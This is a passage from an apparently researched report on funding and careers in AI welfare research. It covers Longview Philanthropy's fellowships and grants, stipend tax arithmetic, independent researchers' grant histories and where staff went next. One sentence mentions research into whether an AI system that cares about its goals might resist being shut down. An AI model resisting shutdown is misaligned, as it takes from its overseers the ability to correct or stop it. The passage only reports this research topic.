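| Typical project grant | Not stated | $50,000 to $2 million |
| Research fellowship through a university | $55,000–$100,000 a year | $55,000–$120,000 a year |
| Research fellowship paid directly | $80,000–$125,000 a year | $80,000–$150,000 a year |
| Length of research fellowship | One or two years | One or two years |
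| Career fellowship | Depends on the plan | A few months to a year |

Longview raised its top rates for research fellows by 20% in a year and kept the bottom rates the same. A fellow on the lowest university rate earns about what Sentience Institute offered in 2023. The highest direct payment is above Rethink Priorities' top salary for AI welfare researchers but well below Eleos's minimum salary for a research scientist.

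The two forms of payment are closer in value than they appear. University fellows also get standard staff benefits and a research budget worth 10% of salary. Longview suggests that directly paid fellows spend 5% to 10% of their money on research and conference travel, which would leave someone on $150,000 with $135,000 to $142,500 for living costs, health insurance and tax. Longview pays directly paid fellows at the start of each year, so they begin with 12 months of funding and don't have to worry that a donor will withdraw partway through.

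A fellow only has to keep meeting the program's requirements to retain the second year of funding, which is much easier than competing for a new grant. A first-round fellow with a one-year award who started in January 2026 would have had to apply to the second round by July, halfway through the fellowship.

Career development fellows receive a stipend that depends on their experience, their location and the length of the fellowship. They can use it for a degree, an unpaid internship, independent study or a gap between jobs. Academics can use it to pay for time away from teaching. Longview Philanthropy doesn't publish a pay range for this track, so applicants have to propose a figure.

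Project grants vary much more. At the earlier estimate of $492,000 a year for a mid-range Eleos scientist, a $2 million grant would pay for four of them for a year. A $50,000 grant wouldn't pay for one Rethink Priorities researcher for six months once benefits and core operations are included. Longview describes these amounts as initial and doesn't set a standard grant length.

### How Longview chooses

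In 2026, applicants for a Longview research fellowship needed a doctorate, or had to expect one by September 2027 or the start of the fellowship, whichever came first. The doctorate had to be in computer science, neuroscience, a related technical discipline, law, medicine or applied social science. Longview would accept equivalent research experience in exceptional cases. Applicants also had to live in a country where Longview can make grants.

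Applicants then sent a CV, about 1,000 words on possible research directions, the papers or other results they hoped to produce, and a short account of their career goals. Longview judged them on their interest in digital minds and their promise as researchers, looking for evidence in their earlier work, publications and references. It used the research plan only to help assess these two qualities, and fellows don't have to carry it out. Their funding doesn't depend on finishing a named project, which gives them a freedom that few employees of small nonprofits have.

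Longview could make an award conditional on the fellow joining an institution, accepting a place at a host Longview suggested, or attending the program's events. It hasn't published how it scores applications, whether it interviews applicants or how long a decision takes.

The first criterion for project grants is how much good the work could do if done well. Longview also weighs the applicants' track record, their interest in the subject and the project's cost. It prefers cheaper projects, all else being equal, but encourages applicants to explain what they could achieve with more money. Established organizations have to show that work on digital minds would suit their strengths, because Longview doesn't want to draw such groups away from important work on other issues.

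In all three tracks, Longview's ideal applicant understands how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks from AI. Concern for digital minds can conflict with efforts to reduce those risks. For example, public sympathy for AI systems might block measures that keep dangerous systems under control, which Longview names as one way public debate could go wrong. This preference may also reassure donors who share Moskovitz's fear that work on digital minds could harm AI safety. It isn't a formal requirement, but it gives an advantage to people who already know the AI safety literature.

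Every applicant also had to explain what they would do without the money. In 2025 Longview asked career transition applicants to name the most likely alternative funder and estimate their chances. The reasoning behind such a question is that a grant achieves little if the work would have happened anyway. If the work is worth $V$ and there is a probability $q$ that it would go ahead without the grant, then

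$$\text{value added by the grant} = V(1-q)$$

In its career development track, Longview gives priority to people who couldn't easily do the work without its help, or whose existing funding is too restrictive. It hasn't published a formula, but a funder that compares how much its grant would add in each case may choose a weaker project. Suppose one applicant's work is worth 100 points and has an 80% chance of finding other support, while another's is worth 60 points and has only a 10% chance. The grant adds 20 points in the first case and 54 in the second, so this funder would choose the second applicant.

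That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it favors people with no other source of money, who will have the most trouble if Longview doesn't renew their funding. It also gives applicants a reason to play down their alternatives. Longview could ask another funder whether it plans to support a project, but it can't easily check what an applicant would do over the next year without its funding.

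### Who is favored and who is left out

Both rounds favored scientists and engineers with a doctorate. In 2025 the research fellowships were mainly for technical researchers, although Longview would consider exceptional legal scholars and applied social scientists. In 2026 Longview treated those fields the same as computer science and added medicine.

Philosophy isn't on the list, but a philosopher with a doctorate and no training in one of the listed fields could still apply for a project grant or a career development fellowship, or ask Longview to make an exception. Longview wanted philosophical work on questions that affect the field's strategy, on what makes an experience good or bad, or on how society should respond to AI systems. It was less likely to fund "purely theoretical philosophy of mind" with no connection to those questions. A proposal on what makes an AI system's state unpleasant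 would fit, but one on whether consciousness is physical probably wouldn't.

This rule is striking because philosophers did much to start the field. Longview acknowledges the need for more conceptual work that compares AI systems with philosophical theories of consciousness. But Freitas-Groff wrote in 2025 that he had once thought there was little to do on AI sentience beyond philosophy of mind and perhaps ethics, and had doubted that either would make much progress. He became more hopeful when he saw that other kinds of work were possible. For a funder with that view, two thousand years of work on the mind-body problem is a reason to fund other research.

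Freitas-Groff described other changes in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026), published under his forum username. He considered positive and negative experience neglected compared with whether AI systems are conscious at all. He wanted more research on when a language model's reports about itself are accurate, and on how trade between AI agents affects the agents' own interests, if they have any. He had also become more interested in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status or seem to. Longview Philanthropy pointed applicants to the expert interviews in *Digital minds governance* as an example of such work.

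Longview prefers open-minded research to advocacy for one view, so someone who wants to campaign for AI rights has little chance of funding. It is more open to people who could broaden the field, including religious scholars and researchers outside the few countries where most of the work takes place.

The career development track became harder for newcomers without contacts. The 2025 page listed degree students and civil servants as examples of suitable people and didn't mention mentors. By 2026, Longview expected most successful applicants to be students or people with an established mentor, with an exception for exceptionally talented people looking for an organization to start. Mentors are scarce in this field, as Long found at Eleos. That shortage already keeps employers from taking on capable people, and it may keep them out of this track too.

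Future Impact Group helps Longview review these applications, and Longview names participants in the group's research program as typical candidates. Reviewers who have worked with an applicant know more about them than the application shows, which puts equally good applicants they don't know at a disadvantage. Longview hasn't published a rule for reviewers who know the people they assess.

### What is known about the results

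Longview has not published the number of applicants, the number of awards or the total paid for either round. The money comes at least partly from a private fund for donors who give more than $100,000, which Longview called the Digital Sentience Fund in 2025. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which lets it support riskier or confidential projects. By contrast, an annual report describes all six grants from its public Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025.

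Without a count of applications and awards, applicants can't tell whether their chances are one in three or one in fifty. Some grantees have a good reason to want privacy, for example because they still work elsewhere, but publishing the count wouldn't identify anyone.

A few recipients have identified themselves. Meek, a PhD candidate at the University of Delaware who builds tests for digital minds and studies how to monitor AI systems, names the consortium as a funder but doesn't give the amount or the track. Longview also supports the University of Toronto's three-year pilot and a training program at Neuromatch, a nonprofit that teaches computational neuroscience online, but neither is publicly tied to a particular round.

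Neuromatch's AI Sentience Scholars program gives the best public evidence of demand. In *December 2025* (2025), Neuromatch announced a one-year pilot that Longview would fund and Neuromatch would run with PRISM and the Institute of Neuroethics. The program offers six months of part-time, remote research with a mentor and a stipend, for people from master's graduates to early postdocs. In *April 2026* (2026), Neuromatch reported 716 applications from 86 countries. Its *2026 AI Sentience Scholars Cohort* (2026) lists 10 scholars from 6 countries, so about 1.4% of applications succeeded.

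Those numbers aren't a guide to the odds in Longview's own rounds, where many people would have lacked the required doctorate. They do suggest that lack of interest isn't the reason the field has too few people. Neuromatch had 13 mentors for the 10 places, and it would need more experienced researchers as well as more money to take on many more scholars.

The program also depends heavily on Longview. Neuromatch's *February 2026* (2026) reports that the organization requested another $60,000 early in the year for an in-person meeting. After the high demand, Neuromatch began discussing the program's future with Longview. Its *August 2026* (2026) lists an expansion bid to the second round among proposals still in discussion or preparation, although the deadline had passed. Neuromatch may already have sent the bid, or it may have been slow to update the list. It hasn't reported an award. Neuromatch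 itself had about 19 months of funding at the end of July, but the pilot was due to finish in December.

Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a directory's copy of a Longview fundraising page, describes about $2.5 million in unfunded consortium proposals that Longview had checked and considered ready to start. This figure is the clearest sign of how much the first round left unfunded, but Longview's pages on the two rounds don't include it. The directory warns that the listing may be outdated, and some of the proposals may have found a donor since.

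If the figure is right, some applicants in 2025 passed Longview's review but were still unfunded when it closed the round. At $100,000 each, $2.5 million would pay for 25 fellows for a year, a large number for a field that then had a few dozen full-time workers. On the same page, Longview describes talent as the top bottleneck. That can be consistent with leaving approved applicants unfunded if Longview thinks the field needs far more people than it has, but those applicants would reasonably see money as the bottleneck.

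The page also gives examples of what new donations could support, including early-career researchers from mentorship programs, an entrepreneur planning a new AI welfare organization, and the advice that Eleos and New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy give to AI companies. These were suggestions to donors, so they don't prove that Eleos received any money.

In November 2025, Freitas-Groff gave a rough breakdown of recent spending across Longview's funds and the donations it had advised on, not just the consortium. About 50% went to field-building, such as training and conferences, and 40% to research. A little over 10% went to work aimed at AI companies, and another 10% to communications, preparation for policy work and other projects. These approximate figures add up to more than 100%.

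He estimated that about a tenth of the field-building money and a quarter of the research money went to work on the role of AI minds in society, or roughly 15% of the total. He most wanted to expand that work and the work aimed at AI companies, both among the smaller parts of the total. The 2026 round moved in that direction by admitting lawyers and social scientists on equal terms.

### The dispute over field-building

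Freitas-Groff gave those figures in reply to Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a Longview fundraising post. Stein-Perlman endorsed Longview's AI safety fund but not its digital sentience fund. He said he held this view weakly and hadn't looked closely at the fund.

He objected that funders should start from the outcome they want and work backward to what would bring it about. The outcomes he considered important were preventing an AI takeover and, if there isn't one, making the very long-term future go well. Humanity or its successors might one day send self-copying spacecraft across the universe, and he thought the most important question about digital minds would then be what kinds of minds they create. He worried that broad field-building attracts people who want to know whether today's AI systems are conscious, or how to improve their welfare in the short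 term. He doubted that Longview could later steer these people toward the more important questions, so he considered the field-building worth approximately nothing. He had a similar but smaller concern about work with AI companies.

Freitas-Groff replied that a good long-term future was his goal too, as long as the work was fairly directly connected to the well-being of AI systems, but he disagreed with Stein-Perlman about how to get there. He thought the projects Stein-Perlman favored would need engineers, lawyers and policy researchers, and the field had very few of them yet. A funder can recruit from machine learning rather than law, and can suggest topics, but it can't target field-building much more narrowly than that. Freitas-Groff also thought that many long-term questions would be hard to answer without a mature science of AI minds, so basic research on sentience would help answer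 them.

Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities who works on AI consciousness, questioned the distinction. He expected that a political decision would mostly determine which kinds of minds people create in large numbers. To influence that decision, the field would need a reputation for good research, a clearer idea of what to aim for, and the trust of the people involved. He saw studying whether near-future AI systems are conscious as a way to build all three. Stein-Perlman answered that he wasn't sure what anyone should do now, but that most people entering the field seemed never to think about the distant future. He had already conceded that there might be no great projects for Longview to fund, and that he knew of none it was missing.

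Shiller is more convincing on method, since even someone who cares only about the distant future needs people who can tell which systems have welfare. Stein-Perlman's doubt about steering is harder to answer. Longview deliberately leaves its research fellows free to change topic, so it can influence what they study mainly through whom it selects. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about what earlier recruits went on to do, but Longview could collect some by following its first fellows for a few years.

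The objection also depends on how much weight one gives to the near term. If the welfare of AI systems in the next decade matters a good deal in itself, people who join the field to improve it are working on the right question, whatever happens later. Someone who gives nearly all the weight to the far larger number of minds that might exist in the future will see much less value in their work. Donors are divided between these views. About half of Longview's spending on the subject went to field-building, so staff of training programs would have the most to lose if its donors came to agree with Stein-Perlman.

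### Whether the range of donors is wider

More funders were willing to pay for AI welfare work in 2026 than just after Good Ventures left, but it is hard to tell how independent they are of one another. The 2025 consortium combined three funders in one application process with one host, so applicants wrote one proposal instead of three but had one main chance to persuade funders. The Navigation Fund has since passed its part to the Astera Institute.

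Macroscopic Ventures is the clearest case of money from the AI boom reaching the field. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists investments in the first two major funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic, and about $30 million in grants across all causes in 2025. Past recipients include New York University's program on mind, ethics and policy. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a 14-person organization that puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments and expects to spend significantly more in future. That sum includes investments, so the $100 million in donations that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts for 2026 may be too high. AI welfare also shares the budget with AI governance, animal welfare and other causes.

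Employees and early investors who became rich through AI companies may also give to Longview's private fund. Longview doesn't name the fund's donors, so outsiders can't tell how many there are or where their money comes from.

Money from AI companies' shareholders can create a conflict of interest. If Macroscopic still owns part of Anthropic and its grants help pay for an outside assessment of Anthropic's models, the assessor depends on an investor in the company it is judging. For its public fund, Longview considers whether support from more than 2,000 small donors would help a grantee show its independence from major funders and industry. An organization like Eleos could benefit from such support, but the fund's six grants in 2025 went to AI policy and to research on AI's capabilities and effects.

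These donors may also leave at the same time, since people whose wealth consists of AI shares would all have less to give if share prices fell.

Besides the consortium's grant, Meek has support from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own budget and reasons for funding research. That support would probably continue if Longview changed its mind. But it is for AI safety research, so it is mostly available to technical researchers who can work on both AI safety and AI welfare.

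## Independent researchers living on grants

Some people study AI welfare on stipends, without an employer. Their funding sources include Longview's fellowships; the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's long-term survival; and Manifund, where donors can back one person's project.

The public record of these grants is incomplete. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) covers 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund says 52 of the recipients asked it not to report on them publicly. Rejected applicants also have little reason to publicize the refusal. Among the five people whose public grants relate to AI consciousness or moral status, one was between jobs, one taught at a university and two were PhD students. There is no sign that any of them lived on stipends alone for years.

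### What the grants paid for

In 2023 Robert Long, who later founded Eleos, had just finished a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and was looking for work. He asked donors on Manifund for $12,000, or five weeks' salary, in a proposal titled *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*. He wanted to write a research strategy and spend more time on experiments instead of giving interviews and applying for jobs and funding.

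The largest donor, Joel Becker, published his calculation, which estimated that media work, job hunting and funding applications took a bit less than half of Long's time, or about 20 hours a week. He rounded the five-week total of 100 hours up to 120 and paid $60 an hour, or $7,200. At the same rate, the full $12,000 would cover five 40-hour weeks. A full year at that rate would pay about $125,000 before tax, but Long had to raise the money for five weeks at a time.

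Long received $12,020 in all, for five weeks' pay, and later called the grant "absolutely clutch". He used the time to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's reports about itself could be evidence of its moral status. By his account, the paper grew into a small research program, including a 2024 study of introspection in language models. But Long and Perez were already working on the paper, and Becker expected the grant to change only a fraction of what Long did. Becker also thought Long didn't need the money "in some sense". He had heard about Long's plans because they had briefly been housemates, which is a way to find funding that most researchers don't have.

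Steve Petersen, a philosopher with a teaching job, has described a much longer run of grants. He studies what it would take for an AI system to care about its goals rather than merely pursue them. A system that cares might have interests of its own and be more likely to resist being shut down. His funding history in Manifund's *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being* shows how often he had to find a new source.

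| Period | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | An extra semester of sabbatical |
| 2022–23 | Long-Term Future Fund | Release from teaching a course |
| 2023–24 | Center for AI Safety, Nonlinear and Ramana Kumar | Amount and terms not stated |
| Fall 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $12,500 for release from a course |
| Spring 2025 | None | |

The Long-Term Future Fund turned Petersen down for 2024–25. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the fall but not the spring, and his evaluators suggested that a limited budget was the only reason. He kept his job and his income but had less time for research, a difference he called "certainly noticeable".

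In 2025 Petersen asked donors on Manifund for $12,000 a semester, enough to drop one course and free about six hours a week. Over a 15-week semester, that is about $133 per hour of research, more than twice Becker's rate for Long. The hourly rate makes Long's cheaper grant look like better value than it was, because Petersen's salary and benefits would have continued after his grant ran out.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, pledged $10,500 of the $12,000 that Petersen raised. Nanda wasn't especially excited about such theoretical work, but thought AI safety lacked reasonable projects to fund more than it lacked money. A few months earlier, Petersen's evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund had apparently had more reasonable projects than they could fund.

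Petersen then found other funding and reported that he wouldn't spend the pledges. Manifund overlooked his report for about a year before returning the money. Petersen wrote that he had "no idea this money was sitting in limbo". His research didn't suffer, but the $12,000 could have paid for five weeks of work like Long's.

Ali Ladak, who had worked at Sentience Institute, received £18,000 (about $23,000) in December 2024 for the final year of a PhD on how people judge the moral standing of animals and digital minds. The money came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, especially from advanced AI. The center's *CLR Fund* lists the grant but not its results. It also lists a July 2024 grant of €2,500 for Hein de Haan's independent research on "Timeless Sentientism", which would cover about 45 hours at Becker's rate.

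Meek, the PhD candidate supported by Longview's consortium, previously worked on AI safety as a MATS scholar and has mentored researchers in another program.

These grants worked best as a supplement to other support, letting a researcher finish a paper, drop a course or complete a degree. Someone who relies entirely on a stipend is in a weaker position, even when the sum looks generous.

### What a $100,000 stipend is worth

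Suppose a single US researcher receives a direct stipend of $100,000 a year for two years and lives in a state with no income tax. The researcher spends 7% of the stipend on research travel, which is in the middle of the range Longview suggests, pays $600 a month for health insurance, and puts $5,000 a year into a tax-deductible retirement account. The example applies 2026 federal tax rates to both years and treats the stipend as self-employment income.

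That last assumption is expensive. An employee and an employer each pay 7.65% of wages toward Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older people. A self-employed person pays both halves, on 92.35% of profit. With $93,000 left after travel, the bill is

$$0.153 \times 0.9235 \times \$93{,}000 \approx \$13{,}140$$

The researcher can deduct half of this tax, along with travel and insurance costs, before calculating income tax. The salaried job in the comparison pays the same amount, but the employer also covers research travel and the full insurance premium.

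| Each year | Direct stipend | Salaried job |
|---|---:|---:|
| Headline pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Research travel | −$7,000 | Employer pays |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | −$13,140 | −$7,650 |
| Federal income tax | −$7,500 | −$12,070 |
| Health insurance | −$7,200 | Employer pays |
| Retirement saving | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Left to live on | $60,160 | $75,280 |

The employee has about $15,100 more to live on each year. An employer retirement contribution would widen the difference. At Rethink Priorities' maximum of 3%, it would add $3,000 a year to the employee's savings.

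The gap between grants comes next. If the researcher has no income for $g$ months after the second year, the money has to last $24+g$ months, and the insurance premiums continue throughout. The amount available each month is

$$\text{monthly budget} = \frac{2 \times \$60{,}160 - \$600g}{24+g}$$

| Time before the next award | Monthly budget | Share of the employee's budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| No gap | $5,010 | 80% |
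| 3 months | $4,390 | 70% |
| 6 months | $3,890 | 62% |

To keep to these budgets, the researcher would need about $15,000 in savings at the end of the second year for the three-month gap, or $27,000 for the six-month gap. Nobody knows in advance how long the gap will be. A researcher who spends $5,010 a month because a renewal seems likely will have only retirement savings to live on if the funder refuses.

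A stipend would have to be about $125,000 to match the $100,000 salary with no gap between grants, about $142,000 with a three-month gap, and about $159,000 with a six-month gap. Longview's top rate for directly paid fellows is 25% above its top rate for fellows at universities, which roughly covers the extra taxes and insurance but leaves little to save for a gap. Even Longview's maximum of $150,000 wouldn't match the salary if the next award took six months to arrive.

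Under US rules, a fellowship that isn't payment for services can be free of self-employment tax, though the recipient still owes income tax. Longview doesn't tie its research fellowships to specific projects, which might help them qualify, but that depends on the terms of the award. With this exemption, the researcher in the example would have about $67,600 a year to live on, even without deducting travel, insurance or retirement saving. Not paying self-employment tax could mean a smaller Social Security pension later. If the income counts as self-employment, a separate deduction for business profits might save about $2,200 a year.

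State income tax would reduce both budgets, and a family's health insurance could cost far more than $600 a month. An annual payment also looks larger than it is because no employer withholds taxes from it. A fellow who receives $100,000 in January owes about $20,600 in federal taxes, usually in quarterly installments.

The Long-Term Future Fund has approached pay by comparing it with industry earnings. The discussion under Long-Term Future Fund (2023) includes a rule of thumb of paying about 70% of what a person could earn in industry. By that rule, a $100,000 stipend suits someone who could earn about $143,000 there. For a scientist who could get OpenAI's minimum of $250,000, it gives $175,000, which is more than Longview pays anyone directly.

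### What an employer supplies besides pay

A salaried researcher whose job ends for lack of money can usually claim unemployment benefits. A self-employed researcher normally can't, because nobody has paid unemployment insurance on the stipend. Employees of the smallest nonprofits may not be covered either, since federal law lets states exempt charities with fewer than four employees. Anyone joining a group as small as Sentience Institute would do well to check whether they would be covered.

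Visas are a stricter limit, because most US work visas require an employer or agent to file the application, and a grant provides neither. A foreign researcher already in the country may break the terms of their visa by taking a stipend for independent work, so they may be unable to accept a grant without a host. A university can sometimes sponsor a visiting scholar, and a few researchers with outstanding records can apply for permanent residence without an employer.

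A gap between grants is less risky in the UK because residents can use the National Health Service without paying an insurance premium, although most people on longer visas pay a surcharge when they apply. In 2026 the main rate of National Insurance is 6% for self-employed people and 8% for employees. Full-time students usually pay no income tax on a scholarship, so an award like Ladak's can leave the recipient with more money than a salary of the same size.

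British researchers who work for themselves get no statutory sick pay or employer pension contribution, and their National Insurance payments don't count toward contribution-based unemployment benefit. Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, is normally closed to anyone with more than £16,000 in savings, so a researcher who had saved the equivalent of $27,000 for a six-month gap would be over the limit. The usual skilled-worker visa requires a sponsoring employer, but the Global Talent visa allows self-employment for people who qualify as leaders, or potential leaders, in their field.

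Money can't easily replace access to people and equipment. When Becker met Long in 2023, Long had ideas for experiments that required access to the most advanced AI models. Long and Becker both had contacts in the field, yet Long was unsure whether to ask a company for a desk and access to its models. A couple of months earlier, a company had more or less turned down a similar request. Becker found it "preposterous" that one of the top experts on the subject would hesitate to ask. A recent graduate working alone would have even less chance of getting that access.

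Longview Philanthropy pays for its fellows to attend an annual summit at New York University and offers computing to those whose experiments need a lot of it. A researcher on a small grant from another funder may have to pay for computing and travel from the same budget as rent. Petersen's theoretical work needs little computing, but he relied on several smaller grants from the Future of Life Institute for conference travel.

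Independent researchers also have to arrange their own supervision. Petersen met two AI safety researchers every week and joined a discussion group on digital minds every other week, so Manifund donors could see that other people were testing his ideas. But the meetings took a lot of preparation, which he rarely had time for while teaching a full load. Peers who meet as a favor have no duty to read a draft or to warn that a project is failing.

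In 2025 Longview Philanthropy prioritized support structures for independent researchers and suggested a dedicated think tank. A year later it invited proposals from organizations that would provide them with office space, logistics and supervision. Researchers who joined one would keep control of their research agenda and gain colleagues, but the organization would need its own grants.

A recognized affiliation also has practical benefits. Universities provide library access and ethics review for experiments on people, and some journals and data providers expect an institution to take responsibility. A researcher doing surveys like Sentience Institute's would need ethics review sooner than a philosopher would.

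A grant that replaces a job can have to cover much more than the lost wage. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk gave Anthony DiGiovanni, a statistics student, about $36,000 so that he could avoid working as a teaching assistant for a semester. He expected this to free up 15 hours a week for 15 weeks. Only $10,800 of the grant was for living costs, and the rest covered tuition.

### Waiting for an answer

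The Long-Term Future Fund is the only one of these funders with a published figure for decision times. Its median response took 29 days in the period up to April 2023, though one applicant wrote in the comments that an application had gone unanswered for about four months, and the fund apologized. There is no newer figure, so the median may be different in 2026.

Its acceptance rate in the same period was 37.4%, counting applications it rejected at first glance. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its income and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that met its standard. It had received about 45% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy and was trying to become more independent, so a researcher with grants from both had less protection against losing funding than it seemed.

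Three fund managers at the Center on Long-Term Risk decide on applications by majority, on a rolling basis, so applicants don't have a long wait for a deadline. But there can still be long gaps between grants. The fund listed ten grants in 2024, then none for ten months after Ladak's grant. The three it has made since then, up to the end of March 2026, total about $8,000, which would pay for less than a month of a $100,000 annual stipend.

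Its payment dates also show that repeated grants can leave months uncovered. In July 2021 it gave Samuel Martin, who studied dangers from interacting AI systems, £12,000 for three months. It renewed the grant twice, each time with £24,000 for six months, and made a fourth payment, for a related project, in January 2023. The first three grants covered 15 of the nearly 18 months between the first payment and the fourth. That left almost three months uncovered, about the same as the shorter gap in the stipend example. The dates don't show when Martin worked, and he may have had other income.

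Longview Philanthropy's calendar creates a different problem. Its first two deadlines were more than a year apart, so someone who just missed the first had a long wait for the second. If Longview keeps to a July deadline, a fellow whose two years end in December 2027 should apply in July 2027. A fellow who missed that date would have to wait until July 2028, after nearly seven months without funding, and then wait longer for a decision.

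### Covering the gap

The easiest way to avoid a gap between grants is to apply early. Applying six months before the current grant ends is safer than applying two months before, even at a fund with a median decision time of 29 days, because the applicant who waited four months would have run out of money with only two months' lead. In a one-year project, six months' lead means applying halfway through, with less work to show, but publishing a short early result, such as a dataset or a draft, can help.

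Applying to several funders helps less than it would if their decisions were unrelated, because funders often share tastes and sources of money. If three funders each accepted 37.4% of applications and decided independently, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 75%. Open Philanthropy had told Petersen that it wasn't emphasizing theory-heavy work, so he didn't expect success there. Nanda pledged money but had a similar reservation. Petersen's teaching job was his best protection if he didn't get a grant.

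Some funders will support researchers during the gap, as Longview can through its career development fellowships. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also given small sums for living costs while people worked out what to do next, including $7,200 in 2021 and $4,900 in 2022. When the pandemic postponed computer science student Johannes Treutlein's degree by several months, the center gave him an extra €20,405 for the months before he could start. It later paid for another seven months because his original stipend had covered only 17 months of what became a two-year course. Researchers can't count on such help, but asking an existing funder to extend a grant is quicker than persuading a new one.

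A host university can solve several of these problems, including insurance and sometimes a visa. It may also ask for a share of the grant to cover its own costs, and the Center on Long-Term Risk limits that share to 10% of direct costs. Longview's referrals to possible hosts help people without university contacts.

Fiscal sponsorship offers a single researcher some of the same benefits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows for this by listing a receiving charity alongside the organization each grant supports. If the sponsor also employs the researcher, it can withhold taxes and usually provide unemployment coverage.

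That protection reduces the researcher's income. Suppose the $100,000 in the earlier example goes to a sponsor that charges 10%. After its fee, the employer's payroll tax, travel and insurance, the sponsor could pay a salary of about $70,400. The researcher would have roughly $54,400 a year to live on, which is $5,800 less than with a direct stipend, or about $11,600 less over two years. In California, where unemployment benefit has long been limited to $450 a week, 26 weeks of payments would come to $11,700. Sponsorship would therefore about break even if the researcher had a six-month gap in work, before counting the time saved on paperwork. With no gap, the researcher would be about $11,600 worse off.

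Short contracts can bring in money sooner. The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy asked for expressions of interest in its two 2026 contract posts by April 30, with start dates from May to July. The form included a short technical assessment. Even the lowest pay for the junior post would, before tax, provide most of the savings needed for a six-month gap.

Both posts are for independent contractors, who pay self-employment taxes and lack unemployment cover, just like researchers on a stipend. The junior post is close to full-time, which leaves evenings and weekends for grant applications. The lead works shorter hours at a higher rate, but needs experience designing and building such tests from start to finish. A philosopher without programming skills would have to find other part-time work, such as teaching.

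## Where people go after these jobs

Sentience Institute, Rethink Priorities and Eleos don't appear to publish what their former staff do next. But team pages, board minutes and personal biographies list 21 people who have done research at one of the three. Of the nine known to have left, four went to universities and one went to an AI company.

### Who stayed and who left

The 21 people counted include founders and managers who also did research. Those from Rethink Priorities are the six original members of its Worldview Investigations team, introduced in 2023. The team first compared causes, and most of its members later also worked on AI consciousness. *Research Publications*, the AI Cognition Initiative's list of its papers, includes two more coauthors of the Digital Consciousness Model, Chris Percy and Adrià Moret. The count excludes them because they aren't on the organization's staff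 pages.

| Employer | Still there in 2026 | Left the staff | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | Janet Pauketat | Jacy Anthis, Michael Dello-Iacovo, Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak, J. Mohorčich, Brad Saad, Kelly Witwicki | Spencer Case, Katerina Manoli |
| Rethink Priorities | Hayley Clatterbuck, Laura Duffy, Bob Fischer, Arvo Muñoz Morán, Derek Shiller | David Bernard | |
| Eleos | Patrick Butlin, Rosie Campbell, Robert Long, Dillon Plunkett | Kyle Fish | |

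Case and Manoli appear in Sentience Institute's staff biographies from 2023, but no later public page shows whether they still work there. Manoli was first author of a paper on digital companionship that the institute published in 2025. That doesn't prove she was an employee then, since Ladak was also first author of an institute paper that year, after receiving a grant to finish a PhD.

The next table counts each leaver once, by the first known destination.

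| Next destination | Number | People |
|---|---:|---|
| University | 4 | Anthis, Ladak, Mohorčich, Saad |
| AI company | 1 | Fish |
| Other nonprofit | 1 | Harris |
| Grantmaker | 0 | |
| Independent work | 1 | Dello-Iacovo |
| Left the field | 1 | Witwicki |
| Unknown | 1 | Bernard |

Of the four people who went to universities, Anthis and Ladak entered PhD programs, so only Mohorčich and Saad are known to have moved into academic jobs. Witwicki's entry is based on a plan she described to the board, and no public biography confirms what she did afterward.

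At least four of the nine (Anthis, Fish, Ladak and Saad) continued to study digital minds. Mohorčich and Witwicki did their known work for Sentience Institute while it still concentrated on farmed animals, so it would be wrong to count them as people who left AI welfare.

Sentience Institute has lost the most people, but its list covers about nine years, compared with less than three at Rethink Priorities and about two at Eleos. Rethink Priorities' *About Us* still listed five of the team's original six researchers in April 2026, or about one departure for every 15 years of combined work. The team had a short funding runway, so thin reserves don't necessarily make people leave quickly.

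### From Eleos to Anthropic, and the other way

Kyle Fish's career seems to be the best argument for taking a job at an AI welfare nonprofit. He co-founded Eleos in 2024 and joined Anthropic's alignment science team in mid-September of that year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. MATS's *Kyle Fish* now lists his title there as Model Welfare Lead.

The details make the advertisement less persuasive. Eleos had been tax-exempt for only about two months when Fish joined Anthropic, and his work at Eleos had been part-time and unpaid. He had also co-founded two biotechnology companies, Telis Bioscience and Alvea, and that experience might well have made him a strong candidate for a new role at Anthropic even without Eleos.

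According to Transformer, Anthropic had also funded early research that led to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, the report Fish worked on before he joined the company. The report came out about six weeks after he started, so the published version can't have helped him get the job, but his work on the draft and the people he met through it could have.

Rosie Campbell moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Eleos. At OpenAI she worked on policy questions such as how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Before that, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell*, she was head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. She started out as a research engineer.

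Dillon Plunkett also trained for years before becoming Eleos's chief scientist. He studied philosophy at Harvard, stayed for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and then held a postdoctoral post and an Anthropic fellowship, according to MATS. For both of them, Eleos was a senior job that drew on earlier experience. A recent graduate who hopes to follow Fish would probably have to build a record elsewhere before Eleos would hire them.

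### From Sentience Institute to Oxford

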